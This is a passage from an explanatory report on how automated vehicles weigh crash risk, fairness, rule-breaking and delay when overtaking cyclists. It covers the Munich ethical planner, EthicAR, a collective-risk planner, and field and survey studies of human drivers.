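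A neural network forecasts where the others will go. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, a doctoral dissertation on the same planner, explains that the network uses up to two seconds of past movement and a picture of the road layout. For each tenth of a second ahead, it gives a most likely position and a two-dimensional bell curve around it, which is wider when the forecast is less certain. The collision probability is roughly the part of the bell curve that lies inside the car's planned footprint:

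$$p \approx \int_{y_1}^{y_2}\int_{x_1}^{x_2} f(x,y)\,dx\,dy$$

Here $f$ is the bell curve, and the limits are the edges of the car. Extra curves for the front and rear of the other vehicle account for its length.

The severity is the harm value $H$ from the first section, which is the probability that the crash causes a serious injury, meaning level 3 or higher on a standard six-level medical scale. The risk to person $i$ on trajectory $u$ is then

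$$R_i(u) = \max_t \; p_i(u,t)\,H_i(u,t)$$

The planner uses the highest value over time because the chances of hitting the same cyclist at successive moments depend on each other, and adding them would count one crash many times. It leaves out age, sex and property damage. Geisslinger and colleagues also decline to say whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury.

The severity curves have flaws. In the crash records behind them, a hit on the driver's side looked worse than one on the other side because the driver's seat is occupied more often. Geisslinger corrected this by making the curves symmetrical. The curves also never reach zero. With the constants Li and Okhrin list for the same formula, $H$ is about 0.011 even when a person's speed doesn't change.

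The formula's error at zero matters when a heavy vehicle hits something light, because the heavy vehicle barely slows down. Geisslinger does not expect the error to matter, on the grounds that two objects whose speed doesn't change are both standing still. But suppose a 1,500-kilogram car at 45 kilometres per hour runs into a cyclist who is riding at 13 kilometres per hour and weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle. The car's speed changes by half a metre per second, and the formula gives its occupants a harm of about 0.0125, nine-tenths of which is the error at zero. On the same curve, the cyclist's harm is about 0.05. The occupants' speed changes by a seventeenth as much as the cyclist's, yet the formula gives them a quarter of the cyclist's harm. The separate curve for unprotected people raises the cyclist's figure, but the occupants' figure stays too high.

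### Five principles

Once every person has a risk value, the planner needs a view about what makes one distribution better than another. The Munich team combined several views, in line with a European Commission expert group's advice to use shared ethical principles. Four of them form a cost function:

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - \frac{w_B}{n} J_R$$

For $n$ road users, the parts are

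$$J_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i, \qquad J_E = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} |R_i - R_j|$$

$$J_M = \left(\max_i H_i\right)^{\gamma}, \qquad J_R = \sum_i r_i R_i$$

$J_B$ is the average risk, so minimizing it minimizes the total. $J_E$ is the average difference between two people's risks and represents equal treatment. $J_M$ protects the worst-off by counting only the most severe harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. The exponent $\gamma$, which is at least 1, shrinks this value to a size comparable with the other terms, which are smaller because they include small probabilities. $J_R$ discounts the risk of people responsible for the danger, with $r_i$ between 0 and 1 but never equal to 1.

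The remaining principle is a cap on acceptable risk, $R_{\max}$. If any trajectory stays under the cap, the planner discards those above it and weighs risk against comfort and travel time for the rest. If none does, the planner minimizes only the risk cost.

Geisslinger's case for a mixture is that each principle gives strange results when it decides alone. The dissertation illustrates this with choices between two options for two people:

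| Principle used alone | Option it selects | Option it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest total risk | One person has a 50 percent chance of harm 1.0, the other no risk | Each has a 50 percent chance of harm 0.6 |
| Most equal risk | Both are certain to suffer harm 1.0 | One has a 10 percent chance of harm 0.1, the other no risk |
| Least severe harm | Both are certain to be hurt, with harms of 0.6 and 0.5 | Each has a 50 percent chance of harm 1.0 |

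Mixing the principles does not necessarily cure the problem with equality. In the 2023 simulations, all the principles had equal weights. With two people and $R_1$ larger than $R_2$, the terms for total risk and equality then add up to

$$\frac{R_1 + R_2}{2} + (R_1 - R_2) = 1.5\,R_1 - 0.5\,R_2$$

Because of the minus sign, the cost falls when the safer person's risk rises. A planner with these weights can therefore lower the cost by endangering someone, even if nobody else becomes safer. The same happens with any number of people whenever $w_E$ is more than half of $w_B$.

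Different weights would remove this incentive. Geisslinger calculated weights from an online survey in which 247 people each answered nine questions, choosing between pairs of options like those in the table. The respondents mostly favoured low total risk and cared less about equality. They were not a representative sample, and averaging their answers gives a compromise that many of them might reject.

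Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticized the planner in the same journal, in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, summarize their complaint as being that the planner takes some principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose each other. Geisslinger would agree that the principles can conflict, which is why the planner weights them. But while a weighted sum produces a decision when principles conflict, it doesn't explain why that decision is fair.

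### Two answers for the cyclist

The running example shows such a conflict. Its invented figures give the following results:

| Measure | FOLLOW | WIDE PASS | CLOSE PASS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expected harm | 1.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Highest expected harm to one person | 0.9 | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| Average difference between two people | 0.6 | 0.13 | 6.5 |

Minimizing total risk favours FOLLOW, but protecting the worst-off favours WIDE PASS, which puts the highest individual risk at 0.8, for an oncoming driver, rather than 0.9, for a cyclist. Equality also favours WIDE PASS, by a wide margin. If the planner averages the total over the three people, as in the Munich formula, and weights the three measures equally, WIDE PASS scores 1.6 and FOLLOW scores 1.83. The lower score is better, so the car overtakes. The planner would choose FOLLOW if total risk had more than 1.7 times the weight of each of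 the other two measures.

The case for WIDE PASS is weaker than this suggests, because under the worst-off principle the new danger to the oncoming driver doesn't count unless someone's risk exceeds 0.9.

The Munich version of the worst-off principle would probably lead to a different choice, because it gives the worst possible outcome full weight however unlikely it is, whereas the figures in the table include probability. For a wide pass, that outcome is a head-on crash, which is likely to be more severe than anything that can happen while the car trails a cyclist at 13 kilometres per hour.

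The formula also adds up only the risks to detected road users. If a bend still hides the oncoming driver, the planner leaves them out, and the total for WIDE PASS falls from 2.0 to 1.2 or less. The person at greatest risk may then have no influence on the decision.

A risk cap of 0.85, applied to each person separately, would rule out FOLLOW and allow WIDE PASS, although most people would expect a limit on risk to make a car wait.

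### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and some designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish version that minimized only the car's own risk and a standard version that did not account for risk. Since most risks were close to zero, they looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users.

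Both versions that considered risk lowered it for everyone compared with the standard version. Compared with the selfish version, the ethical version slightly raised the car's own risk but reduced the risk to other people by a larger amount, with pedestrians and cyclists benefiting most.

The simulated crashes only partly support this. Injuries followed the same pattern overall, but harm to vulnerable road users was similar under the ethical and selfish versions. The team attributes this similarity to the small number of crashes and inaccuracies in the risk model. The planner clearly lowers the risk to cyclists as estimated by its own model, but it is much less certain that it would reduce their injuries.

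The result came with a slightly higher risk for the car's occupants. The effect on travel time is unknown because the paper reports no journey times, and Tolksdorf and colleagues criticize it for leaving travel efficiency open. Other researchers could measure this effect, since the code is public. All 2,000 scenarios take about 48 hours to run on a suitable computer, according to the project's software page, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*.

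The dissertation tests the cap separately. In one scene, the car catches up with a slow scooter. Without a cap, it overtakes because the penalty for driving below its target speed outweighs the risk. With a cap of $10^{-7}$, it stays behind, although it has no explicit rule about distances to scooters. The cap works only when the planner looks two seconds ahead. With a one-second horizon, the car can start a manoeuvre before it can assess the danger.

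Across the 2,000 scenarios, the harm from all crashes added up as follows:

| Cap on risk | Total harm |
|---|---|
| None | 15.21 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 14.13 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 13.32 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 12.00 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 12.73 |

The strictest cap did worse than the one before it. Geisslinger attributes this to the other road users in the simulation, who follow fixed paths and never react, so a car that slows down or stops may get hit by someone who would have braked in real life. That is plausible, but it means the simulation can't show where a sensible cap lies. It also can't show what the car gives up by being cautious, since its average speed barely changed.

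### Should a rule-breaker's safety count for less?

The responsibility principle is the most disputed part of the planner. Combined with the term for total risk, it gives

$$\frac{w_B}{n}\sum_i (1 - r_i)\,R_i$$

so a person with $r_i = 0.5$ counts half. Suppose a pedestrian crosses on a red light, and a swerve would remove a risk of 1.0 from the pedestrian and add 0.6 to the passenger. A planner that minimizes total risk swerves if it counts the pedestrian in full. If it counts the pedestrian half, it doesn't.

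To assign responsibility, the software calculates the area each road user could physically and lawfully reach. If a collision would happen outside a person's area, that person is responsible for it. Drivers also get a small share of responsibility whatever they do, because their vehicles bring more mass and speed into traffic. Someone who could have avoided the crash, such as a driver approaching from behind, gets a share too.

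One objection is that a car can detect a violation but not the reason for it. Geisslinger and colleagues use the philosopher Antti Kauppinen's example of two pedestrians who run into the road, one out of carelessness and the other because somebody is trying to kill them. The dissertation adds the case of a driver who swerves to avoid a vehicle that the AV's sensors can't detect, where the AV would treat a sensible reaction as misconduct.

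The discount could also work as a punishment. Geisslinger accepts that people may see it that way, but replies that it should matter only when the car has to trade one person's risk against another's. $r_i$ therefore stays below 1, because a discount that outweighed the risk itself would favour steering towards the offender. The team also hopes that the discount will deter pedestrians from taking advantage of cautious cars. But keeping $r_i$ below 1 is a safeguard only in the term for total risk. With equal weights, the equality term can still favour raising the risk of whoever is safest, and that may be the offender.

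The discount also causes a problem when the AV itself breaks the rule, as in WIDE PASS. If the discount applied to the AV's occupants, with $r = 0.5$, the total would fall from 2.0 to 1.7, and the manoeuvre would look better because it was illegal. A working version of the discount would need an exception for the AV.

Experiments have not yet answered these questions. The team left the responsibility principle out of the 2,000 scenarios because the simulated road users couldn't respond to the car, and it has not set values for $r_i$.

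### Risk from the other person's point of view

Tolksdorf and colleagues accept that a planner should count other people's risk, but they think the Munich planner wrongly estimates that risk from the AV's perspective. For example, an AV might overtake a slower car through its blind spot and pull in ahead. The AV has access to its own plan and tracks the other car well, so it calculates a low risk. The other driver may feel in danger because they didn't see the AV coming.

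Their planner therefore calculates two risks for each pair of road users. One uses the AV's uncertainty about where the other person will go, and the other uses that person's estimated uncertainty about the AV. Severity can differ between the two sides as well. With $N$ other road users, the costs are

$$J_{\text{ego}} = \frac{w}{N}\sum_{k}\sum_{o} \gamma_k R_k^{\,\text{AV}}(o), \qquad J_{\text{others}} = \frac{w}{N}\sum_{k}\sum_{o} \gamma_k R_k^{\,o}(\text{AV})$$

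$$J_{\text{collective}} = \frac{J_{\text{ego}} + J_{\text{others}}}{2}$$

Here $R_k^{\,\text{AV}}(o)$ is the risk of a collision with road user $o$ at step $k$ from the AV's perspective, $R_k^{\,o}(\text{AV})$ is the same risk from $o$'s perspective, and $\gamma_k$ can give later steps less weight.

The paper says the Munich planner accounts for none of these differences. This is true of uncertainty, but the planner does account for severity, since its harm formula gives a car and a cyclist very different values in the same collision.

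Tolksdorf and colleagues ran 683 CommonRoad scenarios with an egoistic, an altruistic and a collective planner, which minimized $J_{\text{ego}}$, $J_{\text{others}}$ and their average, respectively. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one raised the AV's own risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7 percent and lowered the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. The altruistic planner did worst overall. It put the AV at considerable risk but did not consistently make others much safer than the collective planner did.

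The collective planner hardly reduced the AV's progress. At T-junctions, the AV travelled an average of 52.3 metres with the egoistic planner and between 51.7 and 52.0 with the collective one. In merging scenes, it travelled further with the collective planner than with the egoistic one when others could easily predict it (94.2 metres against 92.6), but less far when they couldn't (91.6). In one of those scenes, a predictable AV sped up into a narrow gap, while a less predictable one slowed down and merged further back. With the altruistic planner, the average distance at T-junctions fell to as little as 46.4 metres.

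These figures are encouraging for the idea of accepting a little more risk to the AV in exchange for a larger reduction elsewhere. But the researchers graded the planner on the same quantity it was designed to minimize, and 547 of the 683 scenarios were variations on a T-junction. The other vehicles did not react to the AV. The researchers also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, as low, medium or high, because methods for estimating it barely exist.

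The idea matters for the cyclist, who can't easily see a car behind or predict what it will do. Counting that uncertainty would make FOLLOW less favorable, which fits the finding that close following causes stress. It would also combine the chance of injury with the feeling of being unsafe, which people may want to keep separate.

### Learning to drive under a limit on risk

Li and Okhrin use the Munich principles differently. Their system, EthicAR, is trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulator and gradually learns to choose those that earn more reward. This produces a policy, a function that turns what the car observes into an action. Each action sets a target speed, a sideways position and a time of up to two seconds in which to reach them. Conventional software then steers the car.

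The reward covers speed, progress, smoothness and arrival, with penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. Ethical risk stays outside the reward, in a constraint:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathcal{J}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\pi) \le \eta$$

$\mathcal{J}(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$. $D(\pi)$ is its expected total risk cost, which combines total risk, equality and worst-off protection with equal weights. The engineer chooses the limit $\eta$. Training solves an equivalent problem:

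$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \mathcal{J}(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(D(\pi) - \eta\bigr)$$

If the policy's risk cost is 0.8 and the limit is 0.6, $\lambda$ rises and the penalty on risk grows. Once the cost drops below the limit, $\lambda$ falls and the policy can pursue more reward. $\lambda$ therefore sets the trade-off between risk and progress, like the weights in a cost function, but the training process determines its value.

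The limit applies to an average over many drives. Unlike the Munich cap, it doesn't forbid any particular manoeuvre, so a policy can satisfy it and still occasionally take a large risk.

Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so a system trained on random samples gets few examples of them. Li and Okhrin made their software revisit the experiences it could learn most from, and gave it a memory of recent movements. In the training runs they show, only the full system kept its risk cost within the limit of 1.0.

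They trained on 1,300 real scenes from Waymo's recordings and tested on 75 others. With the strictest limit, 0.6, the average risks were:

| Training method | Risk to the AV | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Everyone's risk as a fixed penalty in the reward | 0.045 | 0.158 |
| EthicAR, limiting only the AV's risk | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| EthicAR, limiting everyone's risk | 0.029 | 0.071 |

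Limiting everyone's risk cut the danger to others by more than 80 percent compared with training on reward alone. It also put the AV itself at less risk than the selfish version did, which Li and Okhrin attribute to the way road users affect one another. But at the loosest limit, 1.0, the selfish version had the lower risk to itself, 0.025 against 0.031.

It is hard to judge how much progress EthicAR loses. All the systems reached a similar average reward in training, which suggests that it loses little. But the reward combines progress with collision penalties, so a slow car that rarely crashes can score as well as a fast one that crashes more. Li and Okhrin do not report journey times or how often the car reached its destination in the test scenes.

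In one test scene, which resembles the running example, the AV is behind a cyclist on a two-way road and the oncoming lane is full of slow traffic. The system trained on reward alone moved sideways until it was no longer on a collision course, then tried to pass with very little room. EthicAR kept its distance and did not overtake. A careful human would also wait in such traffic, so the scene doesn't contradict advice to overtake when the other lane is empty. A test with an empty oncoming lane would be more informative.

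In another scene, a car turned into the AV's path although the AV had priority. EthicAR gave way, while two of the other systems crashed. EthicAR does not factor in responsibility when it weighs risk. A system that gave half weight to the risk faced by the driver at fault would have had less reason to yield.

### Can a car estimate risks this small?

All these methods assume that the car's probability estimates match real collision rates. For a collision with a harm of 0.1, a cap of $10^{-7}$ allows one collision in a million manoeuvres. Checking such an estimate would take several million comparable manoeuvres, so 2,000 simulated scenarios are far too few.

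The Munich planner, EthicAR and the collective planner all use the same network to predict how other vehicles will move, and there are reasons to doubt its forecasts. Tolksdorf and colleagues found that the forecasts were often physically impossible and too confident, especially for the first moments, and used a simpler method instead. Geisslinger adds that the forecasts' bell curves assign some probability to places where no vehicle could drive, which makes the collision probability on the road too low. The Munich estimates also do not account for errors in detecting other road users or in locating the car.

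The methods can disagree even with identical forecasts. Suppose a forecast centres another road user on the AV's planned position, with a standard deviation of 3 metres in each direction. Adding up the bell curve over the area of a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, with the other road user treated as a point, gives a collision probability of about 0.13. Li and Okhrin's formula, which depends on the AV's distance from the centre of the forecast, gives 1. Their average of 0.398 therefore can't be compared with a Munich cap of $10^{-5}$, although both projects call the quantity risk.

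Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that their risk model is simplified and may be biased. They reply that there will never be a perfect solution, and that this is no reason to keep ethical considerations out of the software. They also argue that an explicit cap on risk lets the public debate how much to accept in exchange for mobility.

The reply works better for comparing trajectories than for enforcing a cap. If every estimate is ten times too high, the same trajectory still has the lowest total risk. But a regulator's cap of $10^{-5}$ would then act like one of $10^{-6}$, which led to more harm in the Munich simulations.

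## How do human drivers decide, and what do people want from automated vehicles?

Engineers often look to human drivers for guidance when choosing an automated vehicle's (AV's) penalty for crossing a line, the priority given to progress and the cap on risk. But what drivers do, what people think is right and what they want a machine to do can all differ, even within one person. In *Law and Order*, Stampf, Knuth and colleagues showed 49 Germans a video of an AV that kept exactly to a 60 km/h speed limit while other cars overtook it. Thirty-two said they would drive differently themselves, but only 10 wanted the AV to.

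### How drivers overtake cyclists

Some of the best evidence on the cyclist case comes from Michigan, where volunteers drove their own cars on everyday trips while cameras and sensors recorded them. Feng, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *Drivers Overtaking Bicyclists*, found 4,789 overtakings in these recordings. State law at the time prohibited drivers from crossing a solid centre line to pass, with no exception for bicycles. On roads with a solid centre line and neither a bike lane nor a paved shoulder, drivers did the following:

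| | Oncoming traffic | No oncoming traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Overtakings measured | 247 | 556 |
| Car crossed the line | 59% | 88% |
| Car stayed in its lane | 41% | 12% |
| Median distance over the line | 0.13 m | 0.75 m |

Drivers normally broke the rule, but their median crossing on a clear road was half the 1.5 metres in WIDE PASS, and hardly any moved completely into the other lane. The study excluded lanes wide enough for a car and a bicycle to travel safely side by side, so the drivers who stayed in their lane were doing something like CLOSE PASS. When a car was coming the other way, many drivers passed anyway and gave the cyclist less room.

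The 88 percent is a share of overtakings, so it excludes drivers who stayed behind the cyclist until the line ended. The share of all drivers who would break the rule must be lower, but these data aren't enough to calculate how much lower.

Kovaceva, Nero and colleagues (2019) found in *Drivers overtaking cyclists in the real-world* that European drivers also give cyclists less room when there is an oncoming vehicle. The driver's age, gender and thrill-seeking made no significant difference. In a thesis covering the same recordings, *Understanding and modelling car drivers overtaking cyclists*, Kovaceva (2019) found that faster cars left more room, but only about a centimetre for each extra kilometre per hour.

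The thesis also reports that when the car was three metres past the cyclist and about to return to its lane, the average time-to-collision (TTC) with the oncoming vehicle was only 1.8 seconds. If both vehicles were travelling at 45 kilometres per hour, they would have been 45 metres apart. Of the limits in the first section, an average overtaking of this kind would count as a concern under the 4-second limit but not as a near miss under the 1-second limit.

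Simulator studies can include the drivers who wait. In *Modelling overtaking strategy and lateral distance in car-to-cyclist overtaking on rural roads*, drivers slowed to follow the cyclist before passing in 91 of 259 manoeuvres. *Influence of oncoming traffic on drivers’ overtaking of cyclists* found that more drivers waited when the oncoming vehicle was fewer seconds away, and that those who waited left the cyclist more room when passing. *How do oncoming traffic and cyclist lane position influence cyclist overtaking* (2020), which used a robot cyclist on a test track, found that drivers kept smaller margins to the cyclist as the situation became more critical.

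Drivers overtaking a cyclist also face a trade-off in when to return to their lane. *When Is It Safe to Complete an Overtaking Maneuver?* (Rasch, Flannagan and Dozza, 2024) describes it as a balance between the risk of a head-on crash if they return too late and the risk of side-swiping the cyclist if they return too early. A head-on crash would endanger the driver too, while the danger of a side-swipe falls almost entirely on the cyclist.

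Many drivers also leave cyclists less space than the law requires when they overtake. *How motorized vehicles overtake* reports 720 overtakings of 38 people who rode a bicycle with an ultrasonic sensor through the German city of Braunschweig. The average gap was 1.61 metres, but 42.5 percent of the gaps were below the legal minimum of 1.5 metres for German towns.

These field studies are little help in estimating the delay drivers will accept before they cross the line, which is the number a weighted planner needs most. Neither the Michigan nor the European analysis included how long the driver had already waited or whether other cars were queuing behind.

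Speeding is at least as common as crossing the line. The British Department for Transport's roadside counters regularly record more than 40 percent of cars exceeding the limit on motorways in free-flowing traffic. According to figures that Stampf and colleagues cite, German authorities penalized about 4.1 million traffic offences in 2022. The most common were speeding, illegal parking and following too closely.

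### How a driver reaches a decision

The psychologist Ray Fuller explained driving as the control of difficulty. According to the summary in *How Much Is Too Much?* (Kalantari, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025), his model's central claim is that drivers lose control when the road demands more than they are capable of at that moment. To prevent this, drivers keep the difficulty within a range that feels manageable, mainly by adjusting their speed. A bend, rain or an oncoming van makes passing a cyclist harder, and a driver who finds it too hard drops back and waits. A tired driver or a beginner should wait sooner than an alert, experienced one.

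Kovaceva uses the related idea of a comfort zone, the set of distances at which a driver feels safe. On this view, drivers accept a trajectory that keeps every hazard far enough away instead of searching for the best one, which psychologists call satisficing. Satisficing resembles the tolerance in a rulebook, which treats all harms below a threshold as equal. But the engineer sets a fixed threshold, whereas drivers accept a smaller gap to a cyclist when there is oncoming traffic.

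Fuller's account explains why drivers hold back, but it doesn't predict when they will act. For that, researchers model what a driver sees. A cyclist of width $W$ at distance $d$ fills an angle of about $\theta = W/d$ in the driver's view. If the car closes in at speed $v$, this angle grows at the rate $\dot\theta = Wv/d^2$, so

$$\tau = \frac{\theta}{\dot\theta} \approx \frac{W/d}{Wv/d^2} = \frac{d}{v}$$

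The result is the TTC, which the driver can sense without knowing the distance or the speed. Kovaceva tested several models of when drivers steer out from behind a cyclist, and those based on $1/\tau$ fitted better than those based on $\dot\theta$ alone. On average, drivers steered away when the TTC with the cyclist was 2.1 seconds, or about 19 metres away at the speeds in the running example. All the models varied widely from driver to driver.

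The simplest of these models has the driver act as soon as the signal crosses a threshold. In evidence-accumulation models, the driver instead adds up impressions over time until they favour one option strongly enough. A simple version for the choice between passing and waiting is

$$x(t + \Delta t) = x(t) + \alpha\,[\text{TTC}(t) - c]\,\Delta t + \text{noise}$$

Here $x$ is the evidence for passing, TTC is measured to the oncoming car, and $c$ is the gap that favours neither choice. The evidence starts at 0, and the driver passes if it rises to $B$ and waits if it falls to $-B$.

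Suppose $\alpha$ is 1, $c$ is 6 seconds, the oncoming car is 8 seconds away, and there is no noise. The evidence rises at first because the gap is longer than 6 seconds, but it falls once the gap shrinks below that. A driver with $B = 1.5$ decides to pass after 1 second. A more cautious driver with $B = 2.5$ never collects enough evidence to pass, and decides after 5 seconds to wait. With noise, the same driver in the same situation will sometimes pass and sometimes wait.

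*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a review, reports that these models capture the full spread of response times, including dangerously late decisions. It also notes that they mostly handle choices between two options and are hard to calibrate on real driving. A driver who can follow, pass wide or pass close has three options, which such a model doesn't easily represent.

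*In the driver's mind* (2024) used this kind of modelling to test whether an oncoming AV could influence a human driver's decision to overtake by slowing briefly and then speeding up again. The slowing had no detectable effect on what participants decided or how quickly. They behaved the same whether they believed the oncoming vehicle was automated or human-driven.

People also misjudge or reweigh small probabilities. *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios* (2019) argues that drivers depart systematically from expected utility, the standard theory in which people weigh each outcome by its probability. AVs that assume otherwise will mispredict them and may crash. The paper uses cumulative prospect theory, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which replaces a probability $p$ with a decision weight:

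$$\pi(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.69$, Kahneman and Tversky's own estimate for losses, people treat a 1 percent chance as about 4 percent. This matters when engineers infer a planner's weights from recorded driving. Suppose again that WIDE PASS causes a harm of 200 once in 100 passes, and that a driver has a harm weight of 10 and a line weight of 20. With true probabilities, WIDE PASS would have a cost of 55 and FOLLOW a cost of 70, so the driver would pass. With the inflated probability, the cost of WIDE PASS rises to about 114, and the driver waits. An engineer who assumed true probabilities would conclude that the driver's line weight was above 30. A car using that weight would be too reluctant to cross road markings, when the driver had waited out of fear of a rare head-on crash.

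### What people judge to be right

Drivers may do things they would criticize in others, so researchers also ask people to judge driving. For *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), Bassam Helou and colleagues prepared 92 traffic scenarios, each with several ways of driving through it, and asked people which of two versions they preferred. The researchers scored every version on 14 driving rules and compared a rulebook that experts had written in advance with models trained on people's answers. The rulebook predicted preferences almost as well as the trained models that were simple enough to interpret.

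This is good evidence that ranked rules can express much of what people think about ordinary driving. It doesn't show that the preferred version is acceptable, since respondents had to choose between the two they saw. They also watched from outside, without a meeting to get to or a car close behind them.

*Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios* (Dario Cecchini, Sean Brantley and Veljko Dubljević, 2023) argues that trolley-style surveys leave out most of what people consider when judging ordinary driving. It proposes studying low-stakes situations in virtual reality, using a model in which a moral judgment depends on the agent's character and intentions, the deed itself and its consequences. People may judge two drivers differently for crossing the same line with the same result if one did it to give a cyclist room and the other out of impatience. An automated vehicle's planning software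 has no equivalent of impatience, although it may put a high weight on avoiding delay.

In a 2017 virtual reality experiment by Leon Sütfeld and colleagues, participants steered a car towards one of two obstacles, which could be objects, animals or people. A simple scale of each obstacle's value predicted their choices well, but participants chose less consistently under severe time pressure. The researchers saw this as an argument for letting software decide. It is also a reason to interpret recordings of emergencies carefully, because they may show what drivers managed to do rather than what they thought was right.

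The most direct judgments on the cyclist case come from the Delft interviews, reported in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025). Only one of the experts said outright that the AV should follow the cyclist, and that expert was the only one with a background in AV law.

### What people want from the machine

The 49 people in the Ulm University survey saw two more videos of a law-abiding AV. In one, it drove past a friend who was waiting in a no-stopping zone and parked 100 metres further on. In the other, it kept the required distance from the car ahead while others kept cutting into the gap. The pattern was the same in all three:

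| Situation | Would act differently themselves | Want the AV to act differently |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 32 | 10 |
| No-stopping zone | 37 | 17 |
| Following distance | 35 | 12 |

Nearly all who would act differently meant to break the rule, although three would have left an even longer gap to the car ahead. At least half of the participants said they would take control from the AV, and about three-quarters said they would in the no-stopping case. Stampf and colleagues suggest that people want to keep responsibility for breaking the law themselves. Alternatively, they may not trust an AV enough to let it bend rules.

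The team then put 30 people aged 18 to 34 in a virtual car and told them to pick up a man standing in a no-stopping zone. They could stop there, or drive on to a legal parking area and wait about 60 seconds for him to walk over. Each person experienced every version of the car twice.

| Version of the car | Illegal stops out of 60 | Average conflict, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 52 | 1.80 |
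| Manual, with a warning | 47 | 3.24 |
| AV that offers to hand over control | 41 | 3.15 |
| AV that stops illegally if the person confirms | 46 | 3.32 |
| AV that refuses | 0 | 3.29 |

Most people in the manual car broke the law to avoid the delay, which is as long as the one FOLLOW causes in the running example. But an illegal stop on a quiet virtual street endangers hardly anyone, so the result doesn't mean they would accept more risk to a cyclist to save the same minute.

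Surprisingly, people felt about as much conflict with a manual car that only warned them as with an AV that refused to make an illegal stop. The reminder of the law seems to have caused the conflict, whoever was driving. Refusing prevented every illegal stop, and people trusted the AV that refused at least as much as the manual car, although a few said that being questioned or refused had lowered their trust. It is not yet known whether older drivers would put up with such refusals on a real commute.

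People outside the car have different concerns. For *How should automated vehicles (AVs) interpret the rules of the road?*, Ricci, Shergold and Parkhurst (2021) held eight focus groups with 65 people in the Bristol area. The participants expected AVs to follow the Highway Code, the British guide to road rules, and some wanted the same rules programmed into every make of car. Cyclists especially looked forward to this because, they said, drivers seldom gave them the room the Code recommends. They also hoped a computer would not be impatient or aggressive. One suggested that an AV could pass closer if it slowed down first.

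But the participants didn't want a car that avoided all risk. They worried that pedestrians would walk out in front of AVs and that a cautious car might never get out of a busy junction. One man said, "Traffic flow depends on people taking chances, exactly the chances that cause incidents." Others in his group thought engineers could program a tolerance for calculated risks.

Opinions on waiting behind a cyclist depended on the circumstances. One participant said a passenger looking at a phone might not care at first but would lose patience as the delay grew. In the countryside, people might be really annoyed to travel at 20 miles per hour when the car could do 60. The phone example suggests that automation could change how much people value their time. If passengers mind waiting less than drivers do, a delay weight learned from human drivers will be too high for an AV.

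The Bristol participants were better educated than the British public, and mostly white and middle-aged. They were also imagining cars they had never encountered. Their comments help identify what people care about, but can't be used to estimate how many people would accept a given delay or passing distance.

### Where people and planners differ

Like human drivers, a planner with fixed weights changes its behaviour when conditions on the road change. For example, an oncoming van raises the expected harm of WIDE PASS, so the car may wait.

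A planner normally picks the trajectory with the lowest cost, while a driver may take the first one that feels comfortable. Drivers also seem to change how they weigh one goal against another, giving a rare disaster more weight than its probability implies or accepting a smaller gap when they feel pressured. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, point out that drivers also differ from one another, that traditional methods such as model predictive control don't account for this variability, and that simple models of drivers as reward maximizers are known to misrepresent them.

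Drivers also rely on informal agreements. People in Bristol described catching a driver's eye before crossing, or flashing their headlights to let someone in. These signals let two people agree to set aside the usual right of way. An automated vehicle's planner can estimate where a pedestrian will walk, but it can't make that kind of agreement without some way to signal back.

Kalantari and colleagues note that no single following distance is safe in every environment. An engineer can make the required distance depend on road type or weather, but can't tell from drivers' habits which differences in distance reflect sensible adjustments and which come from carelessness.

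### Should human practice be the standard?

The best argument for having automated vehicles copy human drivers is that everyone else on the road already expects human driving. A car that brakes or hesitates where no person would can surprise the driver behind. Ricci and colleagues add that legislators wrote traffic law for people and authorities apply it with some discretion, so following it literally may not produce the driving anyone intended.

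Widespread violations can also be a sign that a rule doesn't suit the situation. Michigan drivers who crossed the centre line into an empty lane were usually giving the cyclist more room, which served the purpose of safe passing better than staying in their lane. Feng and colleagues therefore suggest that legislators consider an exception for slow vehicles when the road is clear. They also propose using their measurements as a benchmark for AVs.

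However, speeding is just as ordinary, and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has for years classed more than a quarter of American road deaths as speeding-related. Overtaking cyclists is dangerous too, and accounted for 239 of the 841 cyclist deaths in the 2016 American figures that Feng and colleagues list. In their own recordings, one driver in 13 was using a phone or otherwise distracted within five seconds of passing a cyclist.

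An AV that copied typical human decisions without the distraction would already prevent some crashes. This partly answers the argument, raised by Ricci and colleagues, that AVs must drive differently from people to improve safety. But drivers often choose to speed or pass closely, and copying those choices would be unfair to the people they endanger, even if the AV were always attentive.

Recordings from inside cars also show only what drivers were willing to do. Drivers tend to feel unsafe when an oncoming vehicle is near, and cyclists when a car passes close and fast, so a standard based on drivers' comfort will give too little weight to how safe cyclists feel. Drivers don't clearly want such a standard, since in all three Ulm situations most people wanted the AV to obey a rule that they would have broken.

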